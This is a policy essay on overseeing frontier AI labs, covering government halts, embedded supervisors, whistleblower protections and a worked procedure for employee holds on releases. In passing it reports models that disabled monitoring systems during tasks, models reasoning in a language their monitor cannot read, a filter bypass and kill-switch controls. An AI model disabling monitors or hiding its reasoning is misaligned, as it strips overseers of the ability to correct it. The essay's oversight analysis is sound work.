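On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

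The order was an export-control directive, and the government cited national-security authorities for it. But Perez, writing in October, found that the government had not published the directive or stated its exact legal basis. The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the filters, and it disclosed no specific national-security finding.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

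A technical reviewer could have checked the first two claims. If other public models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little. The absence of harm is a weaker argument, because a halt has to come before the harm to prevent it.

The government restored access in stages. By June 26 it had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic then relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Anthropic also committed to protocols for future releases.

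This was a sensible way to end the halt because it depended on fixing a known fault. But export control was a poor tool for starting it. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending networks. An official with the authority to act on safety grounds could have suspended only the public version until the company repaired the filter.

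Even if the halt was justified, the government gave people little reason to trust the decision. It published no standard, so other laboratories couldn't tell whether a similar weakness in their own filters would lead to the same order. As far as the public record shows, no independent body ruled on Anthropic's objections before the models returned. Anthropic had also been in open conflict with the Defense Department since February. Nothing public shows that this influenced the directive, but outsiders can't rule it out while the government keeps its findings secret.

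### An evaluator who can't stop anything

Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators on September 12. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction without promising to follow it, saying that the details still needed work.

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues still described the evaluators' access as something Anthropic had promised and would write into a contract. The engineer would want to see that contract, the evaluators' names and a list of what they are not allowed to see. Until a company publishes these, outsiders can't tell how much of the commitment it has carried out.

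Anthropic had pointed to bank supervision as its model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things Anthropic's evaluators would lack. The bank doesn't control their pay, they can escalate through known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and they can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk at the company, even one allowed to publish, is closer to an auditor than to a supervisor.

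Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each laboratory, whom all the participating companies would pay through a common fund. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and could stop the company from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

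This would help the engineer a good deal, because the supervisor could read the same logs she had read and she wouldn't have to explain the company's systems to a distant agency. Under the plan, the supervisor would also keep the names of people who challenge a decision out of the public record.

An evaluator without such power could still be useful. If she could disclose that OpenAI was releasing a model without repeating two tests, its executives would have to defend that in public. An outside decision-maker would also need her evidence. But Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that a company can ignore her, and it has the strongest reasons to do so when a delay would be most expensive.

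The supervisor's authority could initially come from a contract with the laboratory. The New York clearing house supervised its member banks in a similar way before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But a laboratory facing a costly stop could cancel the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that customers, insurers and cloud providers could insist on supervision, but concede that only a law would bind unwilling companies.

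They would also have the stops take effect only once enough laboratories have signed, so that the first to sign isn't at a disadvantage. That makes sense for rules on the pace of training. A ruling on one faulty release would put a company at much less of a disadvantage, so a single laboratory could accept such rulings without waiting for the others. If its release system also required a code from the outside decision-maker, the company couldn't release the model just by withdrawing from the contract.

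### Expertise, speed and pressure

Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the laboratories, used to work for them, or hope to. An outside decision-maker would depend on these people for expertise and on the company for access. This dependence matters less for narrow questions, such as whether anyone has tested the version due for release.

Critics overstate the problem of speed, at least when a government wants to act. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes, and in 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release.

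Agents that are already running are harder to stop. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene, including the model, its connections to other services, the servers and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and cutting off one may leave work continuing elsewhere. None of these interventions can recall a payment or an email. The engineer's release is much easier to halt because the company still has the model.

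An outsider may also come to serve the company it oversees. The FAA had let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX before the crashes that killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test independence by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their pension. They also want fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at the laboratory. These rules would reduce the company's influence but not remove it.

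A supervisor with enough power may still fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The outside decision-maker should therefore record its reasons whether it stops a release or lets it proceed.

Some of the evidence has to stay secret. If the government had published the bypass for Fable 5, more people could have used it. But it could have published the legal basis, the kind of fault and the condition for lifting the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for their decision records, under which officials may classify a record's contents but not its existence.

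Political misuse is the most serious risk. A president could use a safety power to punish a company that had refused a military contract, or leave a favoured one alone. Lieu's bill would give the power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. President Trump has shown that he will intervene in a technology company's affairs. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 he and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

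A government may also want a model released against the advice of the staff who built it, for use by its military or to stay ahead of China. The outside decision-maker should be able to lift a hold but not order a release, so that the company can still decide to wait after the hold ends.

An independent agency with a narrow statute and leaders who serve fixed terms would be safer than a cabinet secretary. The statute should allow a halt only on listed safety grounds, and a company's politics, contracts and customers should not be among them. This would give a court specific limits to enforce, though it wouldn't stop a determined president.

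### The ruling, the wait and the appeal

The outside decision-maker could review a dispute in three ways. It could assess from scratch whether the model is safe, which would take months and more knowledge than anyone has. It could check only whether the company followed its own rules, which would be quick but of little use if the rules are weak. Or it could judge whether the company has answered the specific objection with evidence that a competent reviewer would accept.

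The third standard seems best. In the engineer's case, the outsider would ask whether the results of the two tests are still evidence about the retrained model. If nobody can show that they are, the outsider would order the company to repeat the tests.

The burden of proof should depend on whether the company can undo the step. Publishing weights can't be undone, so the company should first have to show that it has answered the objection. For a release it can withdraw, the hold should end unless the outsider finds a specific gap in the evidence that could matter to safety. Either way, an order to halt should state what would lift it, such as the filter repair that eventually ended the halt on Fable 5.

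The hold should continue until the outsider rules, because otherwise the company could release the model first and make the ruling pointless. But the outsider needs a deadline. Canada's federal government once took almost eight months to dismiss a refusal as frivolous, and a laboratory could hardly wait that long for each disputed release.

The figures from the earlier examples give a rough limit on how long to wait. With the error rates assumed for committee members, a two-two vote raises the chance that the model is faulty from 5% to about 8%. If the loss, the daily cost and the 60% chance of catching the fault stay the same, waiting up to 20 more days would be worth the cost. But a case that has divided a committee is probably harder than most. If the outsider has only a 30% chance of catching the fault, the limit falls to 10 days.

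Five working days would therefore be a reasonable deadline, with one extension of up to five more if a particular test is still running. If the outsider misses the deadline, the hold on a reversible release should lapse, and the outsider should have to explain why publicly. The hold on an irreversible step should stay in place, and either side should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

Emergencies need a faster rule, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. If agents were attacking another company's servers, for instance, the supervisor inside the laboratory might be allowed a 72-hour stop. Someone other than the person who started the stop would then decide how long it lasted.

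Both the company and the objector should be able to appeal the outsider's decision. The company has the money at stake, but if only it could appeal, an outsider afraid of being overturned would tend to rule in its favour. The appeal should go to a court, or to an arbitrator while the arrangement rests on a contract. The judge or arbitrator should decide whether the outsider applied the published standard fairly to the evidence, not whether the model is safe. US courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, so Congress would need to write that standard clearly.

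An order to halt should stay in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. If the outsider lifts a hold, the company should be free to go ahead with a release it can withdraw. It should have to wait two more working days before publishing weights, so the objector has time to ask the court to keep the hold in place.

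## Protecting the person who objects

Every stage so far depends on one person filing an objection, and she may not file it if she expects to lose her job. In an earlier example, five people saw a real fault and each had a 30% chance of speaking up, which made it 83% likely that at least one would. If a colleague's firing cut each person's chance to 10%, the figure would fall to 41%, and the company would miss more than half of such faults even though its written procedure hadn't changed.

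Whistleblower laws mostly protect people for passing on information, not necessarily for stopping work or refusing to do it. Suppose the engineer reports the retraining on Monday, and on Friday she refuses her manager's instruction to start the release. The company can fire her for disobeying the instruction and say, perhaps truthfully, that it never minded the report. Most of the American employers in Hilgert's case files gave explanations of this kind.

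A laboratory can close part of this gap without new legislation. If its employment contracts allow any employee to start a hold and to refuse work on a step that is on hold, a manager can't easily call either action disobedience.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 the main obstacle to speaking out was the contract. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter (text in VentureBeat, *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many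 of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The letter asked companies to stop enforcing such promises, set up an anonymous channel, tolerate open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI dropped its equity threat, and California now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel. Staff and management still dispute how much criticism OpenAI tolerates. The request about going public has made the least progress in the United States, where none of the laws and bills below protects an employee who gives company secrets to the press.

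### California's two laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies. An engineer qualifies only if her job includes handling such risks, and contractors and outside testers don't qualify.

One of the two grounds for protection is that a covered employee has reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in a listed way, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign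 for stronger protection, argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that legislators should leave the list open. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off would probably not have met this standard, because a chatbot that harms its users one at a time doesn't cause a single large incident.

The other ground is that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, and the engineer may find this much easier to show. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If her company has promised to test the version it releases, she can report a breach without proving that anyone is likely to die.

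The engineer may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside safety groups. If a covered employee uses the company's anonymous channel, the company must update her every month. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused. Monthly updates would help with a long-running problem, but the engineer's first could arrive weeks after Friday's release.

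SB 53 doesn't protect a refusal to take part. California's general whistleblower law does, but only if the activity would break the law. An engineer who refused to launch a model because she thought the launch would breach her company's published framework might therefore have a claim under the general law. But a state appeals court has held that the activity must actually be illegal, so she would bear the risk of having misread the framework. The general law also protects reports of illegal conduct, whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job.

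### Europe, Washington and New York

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. The report has to concern a breach of EU law that has happened or is very likely to happen. A safety objection can meet this requirement because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the engineer reasonably believes that her company is about to release such a model without doing so, her report concerns a breach of EU law.

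The EU Whistleblower Directive protects staff for reporting a concern but not for refusing to work. It allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, which is far too slow when a release is days away. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the public is in imminent danger. Member states enforce it through their own laws and courts, so it would probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

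US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect them when they report security lapses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if that failure was legal. They would have six years to bring a claim. As introduced, the bill protects people who give information or help investigations, but it does not expressly protect people who refuse to work.

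Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Like Lieu's kill switch bill, Grassley's will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

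The broadest protection is in Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors, whether or not objecting is part of their job. It protects them if they report, object to or refuse to take part in any activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Law | Contractors? | Lawful but dangerous conduct? | Objections made as part of the job? | Refusal to take part? |
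|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably | No |
| California's general law | No | No | Yes | Only if the activity is illegal |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Partly, through the duty to reduce systemic risks | Probably | No |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably | Not expressly |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | Yes |

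An engineer in a laboratory's New York office may therefore be able to refuse work that a colleague in San Francisco could not. She would still have to show a "specific" danger, which is hard to do with AI, and her manager could give the work to someone else.

Whether protection covers objections made as part of the job matters more in a laboratory than in most workplaces. Ganz and Koch warn that a company may argue that a tester who reports a failed test was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle. Without a clear rule against this argument, the people a company pays to find danger could have the least protection when they report it.

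### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, according to Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang was a programme manager.

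*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened beforehand. Over the summer, the three researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning from people. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

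Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

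The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that nobody gave them written reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He had sent Greenblatt a version of his proposal, but says OpenAI had authorised the contact and that he had removed company secrets first.

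Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Its October 9 statement refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman later said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. The company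 says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it had given no public details of the violations when The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* appeared later in October.

Evidence that has emerged since the firing bears on the wider dispute but doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the three researchers. They feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in late October the company announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during a task, which gives some support to the three researchers' worries about monitoring.

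On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter also cites a New York Times report that, in the months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, employees raised an objection internally before the break-in, though it was about monitoring in general and not the strange traffic that engineers saw in May.

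Both accounts of the firings could be partly true, because an employer can be readier to punish an employee for breaking a rule about messaging apps if she is a critic. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post fits the company's claim that it tolerates criticism, but it also means managers knew who the critics were.

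Staff had seen similar disputes before. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire him. Staff who don't know which rule he broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it, and may decide it is safest to say nothing.

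SB 53 would probably protect only part of what the three did. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who may well count as people with authority over him. But the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Redwood, and he would have to connect the proposal to a specific and substantial danger or a breach of SB 53.

### Leaving, or organising

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, three weeks before OpenAI fired its researchers. He told an interviewer his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

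A number of people shared Coxon's worry and were discussing it in private chats and at dinners, where nobody had to answer them. A trusted stop-work procedure would have given them another way to raise it, though perhaps not the one Coxon wanted. He thought the whole field was developing models faster than companies could control them, and a hold on one release would not have changed that.

The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged people who had not resigned to think about how to use their leverage from inside. The coalition could give a lone objector some of the support that a union gives a Canadian worker, but it has no seat on any review committee and can't pause a release.

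### Proving it, and being paid while you do

Few employers admit to retaliation, so the burden of proof often decides the case. Ganz and Koch recommend the two-step test that SB 53 already uses. The employee first has to show that her objection more likely than not contributed to her firing. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This test suits cases with mixed motives, because she doesn't have to prove that the company's stated reason is false.

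They would also presume that any punishment within 90 days of an objection is retaliation, as California already does for some claims. This works well for the engineer, who may object once in her career. But a safety tester raises concerns nearly every week, so the presumption would always apply to her. It would be better to start the 90 days only when someone files a formal objection that puts a step on hold.

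Interim relief matters because a lawsuit can take years and most people can't go that long without pay. In Great Britain, a dismissed whistleblower who applies within seven days can get an order that continues her pay until the hearing, if she seems likely to win. The American trucking law goes further by requiring the Labor Department to order the company to take a driver back at once if investigators find reasonable cause to believe him. The company's objections don't suspend the order.

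A laboratory may reasonably hesitate to give a suspected leaker access to a model's weights while the case continues. It can still pay her and let her shares vest, and restore her access if she wins. Staying on the payroll would also help foreign staff, who may have to leave the country soon after losing a job that supports their visa. Ganz and Koch want the law to let them stay while they pursue a claim.

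Shares need explicit protection. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. An award that replaced only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. The valuation date also matters. If an engineer loses $1 million of unvested shares and the price doubles before she wins her case, an award at the old price pays her half of what the shares are now worth.

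Even full compensation may not deter a company from firing someone who objects. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost $5 million. If the company avoided a ten-day hold by firing the engineer and later paid her $3 million, twice what she lost, it would still be $47 million better off. Ganz and Koch therefore suggest fines set as a share of revenue, and criminal penalties for the managers responsible.

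A simpler remedy is to keep the hold on deployment in place after the objector leaves and let her still give evidence to the review committee. This removes the most tempting reason to fire her, which is to deploy sooner, though managers might still do it out of anger or to warn others.

### Anonymity in a small team

If only three people could have known about the retraining, managers may guess, perhaps wrongly, that the most outspoken of them filed the anonymous objection. Ganz and Koch would therefore also protect people whom a company merely believes to be whistleblowers. A laboratory could go further and, for 90 days after the objection, require an independent check before it punishes any of the three. Managers would then have little reason to guess who objected.

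Investigators can also avoid exposing the objector by asking for the files of several recent models, not only the one that raised the concern. The company should ban any attempt to identify an anonymous objector, including by searching phones, unless it has separate evidence of a leak. If it has such evidence, a body that doesn't answer to the release team should approve the search and limit it to that leak.

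### What the company may keep secret

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs. A rival could copy them, and a foreign government could use them without the company's safeguards. The firings came weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. A laboratory that couldn't dismiss people for leaking would have trouble keeping secrets.

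Staff need to know in advance whom they may tell and what they may share. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for talking to auditors. Anthropic has begun to do this with its October agreement, which gives METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic also told its own staff to share information with them, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

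That exception is understandable, but Balesni and his colleagues were worried about architectures. If evaluators can't see how a model is built, staff can't show them that the design makes the model harder to monitor. A company could instead clear one or two evaluators to see its most sensitive designs, on its own premises and under a strict duty of confidentiality. It should also give staff an approved way to message those evaluators, so that nobody has to decide whether Signal is allowed.

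Companies also have to deal with bad-faith objections. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file an objection to make herself harder to dismiss. She would gain little if the company had dated records of her poor work from before the objection, because it could then probably meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Ganz and Koch would protect an objector whatever her motive, even a grudge, as long as she reasonably believes what she reports. She would lose that protection if she knowingly invented a fault.

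When a company wants to discipline someone who has recently objected, it should give her written reasons specific enough for her to answer. A reviewer whom both she and the company accept should see the evidence in confidence before the decision takes effect. The company could suspend her access in the meantime if it feared a leak. Such a reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI's evidence against the three employees is as strong as the company says, without revealing secrets, and the employees could have challenged any weak evidence while they still had their jobs.

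## A complete procedure, from hold to restart

Hastings-Woodhouse has published probably the most detailed plan for how one employee could stop work on a frontier model and how the work would restart. Under her plan, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a training run. The employee needs only one other person, a designated contact who carries out the instruction. Senior staff take turns as the contact and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

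The employee must then justify the halt in a report to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within the hour. If the threat seems credible, the report goes to the board and a senior government official within several hours after that. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. Before a restart, the technical team must present a safety case that includes emergency plans, and the board then makes the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board's vote should require a supermajority.

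She doesn't say what happens if nobody senior answers within the hour. The pause would lapse if it needs approval to continue, but the run would stay paused if it needs the board's approval to restart.

### From a government project to a company

In the government project Hastings-Woodhouse had in mind, Congress would give the board legal power to stop work, and the president could order a halt too. In a company, the directors are also responsible for how well the company does, so a dispute that ends with them stays inside the company. A company therefore needs an outside decision-maker as the last stage.

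Unlike a government project, a company also has to worry about less careful American rivals when it sets its thresholds, so it needs a deadline at every stage. Without deadlines, managers will have a strong reason to keep objections out of the procedure.

Her plan is mostly about training and internal use, and none of the four checkpoints she suggests is a public release. Companies have customers, and releasing or withdrawing a model can harm them. The one-hour report also suits a training run, where a model may already be doing damage. If the release is five days away, rushing would only make the report worse. The single contact and the early written reasons would need few changes to work well in a company.

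### Five days before release

Suppose a company has a filter that should stop its new model from helping people make biological weapons. The release plan required tests in English and four other languages, and the filter passed them all. On a Thursday morning, with the release due at noon on Tuesday, an evaluator tries 200 dangerous requests in Bengali, and 44 get through. The company's limit is 5%, or 10 in 200.

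She files an objection at 10:00. The contact puts the release of this version on hold, including any early access for selected customers. Company staff may keep using the model, and the release team may continue testing, preparing the launch and repairing a copy of the filter. These terms apply at every step unless someone narrows the hold in writing. The timings below, like every figure in the case, are illustrative.

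| Deadline | Who acts | If the deadline passes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:15 | The contact | The release system blocks the release automatically | The objection, with the time of receipt |
| Friday, 10:00 | A reviewer from outside the release team | The hold continues | Reasons for continuing or ending the hold |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The investigator | The hold continues and the case goes to the committee | Findings, with the evaluator's corrections |
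| Second Tuesday, 10:00 | The review committee | The hold continues and the case goes outside | Each member's vote and reasons |
| Third Tuesday, 10:00 | The outside decision-maker | The hold ends, because the company can withdraw this release | A ruling, or a public explanation of why there is none |

The first five days had almost no effect on the company, because the release wasn't due until Tuesday. If everyone used all the time allowed, the release would be two weeks late.

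Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a record of a decision should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The same list would work for each of these steps.

### If the evaluator is right

By Monday the investigator has asked a Bengali speaker to translate the requests again. The filter lets 38 of the 200 through, so the fault is real. The release team replies that the model's answers are too vague to help anyone. The investigator isn't a biologist and writes that he can't settle this, so the case goes to the committee and the release date passes.

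One of the committee's five members designed the filter, so he steps aside, and his deputy is on leave. The other four ask two biologists to read the answers. One biologist thinks six of the answers would save an attacker weeks of work, while the other thinks a good library would help just as much. The committee splits two-two.

The outside decision-maker asks whether the company has answered the objection. She compares the Bengali answers with the model's unfiltered English answers and finds the same steps in both. If the company blocks this information as dangerous in English, it can hardly call it harmless in Bengali, particularly since anyone can translate it. On Friday she rules that the hold will continue until the filter meets the 5% limit in Bengali and every other language the company advertises.

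The release team has been repairing its copy of the filter since the first Thursday, so it can meet these terms by the following Tuesday. The model comes out two weeks late. The company could have avoided most of the delay by fixing the filter in the first week and asking the investigator to check it, instead of arguing about whether the fault mattered.

### If she is wrong

Now suppose the evaluator had used a translation program that softened her requests, turning a question about making a toxin into one about which plants contain it. When the investigator repeats the test with proper translations, only 7 of the 200 requests (3.5%) get through, which is within the limit.

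The evaluator accepts that her translations were bad, but she isn't satisfied. With only 200 requests tested, a result of 3.5% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. She wants the company to test 400 more. The release team answers that the filter passed because its result was under the 5% limit. The committee, again one member short, splits two-two over whether to run the extra tests.

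The outside decision-maker orders the 400 extra tests, which take two days. Eleven get through the filter, bringing the total to 18 out of 600, or 3%. The upper end of the plausible range is now just under 5%, so on Friday she rejects the objection and the hold ends. The ten-day delay costs the company $50 million, at the $5 million a day assumed in earlier examples, even though the filter was good enough all along.

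Most of that loss was the committee's fault, because it could have ordered the same tests a week earlier. Any two members should therefore be able to order a test that will finish before the committee's deadline. If the new translations had satisfied the evaluator on Monday, the hold would have ended before the release was due and caused almost no loss.

The record should say that she had a reasonable belief and made a mistake in translation. Neither is a reason to punish her, though she would need new evidence to get a second hold. The company also now has a Bengali test that its release plan should have included.

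### What silence should mean

The most important choice in this procedure is whether the hold on the model ends or continues when a deadline passes without a decision.

The argument for release is that a hold starts with one person's reasonable belief, which is weak evidence for stopping a product indefinitely. Reviewers who lose nothing by waiting may well wait, and they can expect more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. If models stayed on hold until the committee decided, it could block a release without ever voting against it.

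One reason to keep the hold is that the company controls the investigator's time, the evidence and the committee's schedule. If the model could be released without a decision, managers could get it released by delaying, and they would have the most reason to delay when the objection was serious. Another reason is that a needless hold is easier to undo than a bad release.

When a decision is late, it seems best for the default to disadvantage whoever can speed it up. In the first two stages that is the company, which can give the investigator more help or free the committee's members from other work, so the hold should stay in place. In the third stage, the outside decision-maker loses nothing by being late, so the hold should end if the deadline passes without a decision, unless the step is irreversible.

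A company could use up the outsider's time by handing over logs slowly, so any time the outsider spends waiting for evidence from the company should not count toward the deadline.

Some of OpenAI's research systems already stop by default when they can't get permission to continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every request for model output in these systems needs permission from the company's Control Room service, so if the service fails, all requests fail too. This default causes fairly little disruption, since engineers can usually repair a broken service much faster than a committee can settle an argument. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar default for an employee's objection.

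### When the model is still in training

During training, a filter that fails in Bengali would hardly matter, because nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Suppose instead that the model has begun to write its reasoning in Bengali, which the run's automated monitor can't interpret. The run is then effectively unsupervised, and the model could do damage while people investigate.

The evaluator should be able to stop this run at once and explain within the hour, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. A second reviewer should answer within perhaps four hours instead of a day. Other runs may continue, as may work on saved copies of the model that have no tools or internet access. If nobody answers, the run should stay stopped. The company loses time and leaves some computing power idle, but it can restart from the last saved copy.

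OpenAI has most of the tools for this. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to end a job. The research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. The evaluator would need to end another team's job, and it is unclear whether a researcher may do that.

### When the public already uses the model

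Stopping a model that people rely on can itself cause harm. Perez distinguishes a process plant from an escalator because operators have to shut the plant down in sequence. Something similar is true of a model in public use. If a clinic uses the model to explain prescriptions to Bengali-speaking patients and the company cuts it off, a patient may take the wrong dose.

The hold should therefore cover the dangerous function and leave as much of the service running as possible. The contact could block biology requests in Bengali, or send them to a weaker model, as Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 did. Withdrawing the model only from Bangladesh and India wouldn't help, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request. The filter would probably block some of the clinic's questions, so the company should warn its customers and offer them the previous model in the meantime.

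One person should be able to start the narrow block, but a full shutdown should need a second person's agreement unless the model is already hurting people. The deadlines should be shorter than for a planned release, perhaps one day for the investigator and two for the committee, because customers are exposed to the fault during the review.

If nobody decides in time, the narrow block should stay. A default for a full shutdown is harder to choose, because either default may do harm. The company should name someone in advance who must decide about the shutdown by each deadline, and should test the fallback before anyone needs it.

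### Terms for a restart

The company should write down what would end a hold before it starts the repair. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about safety reviews, borrowing from medical trials, where researchers state in advance what will count as a pass. Otherwise people tend to adjust the standard to fit the result.

The first condition for the Bengali filter is that the repair works on requests the repair team has never seen. If the team could practise on the test requests, the filter might learn to block those and little else. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch a model's bad behaviour can teach it to deceive or flatter. If no request gets through, about 60 new ones are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such requests would succeed, and about 300 are enough to show that fewer than 1% would. Testing 20 languages would take 1,200 or 6,000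 requests. The calculation assumes that the requests resemble what attackers would really try, which nobody can guarantee.

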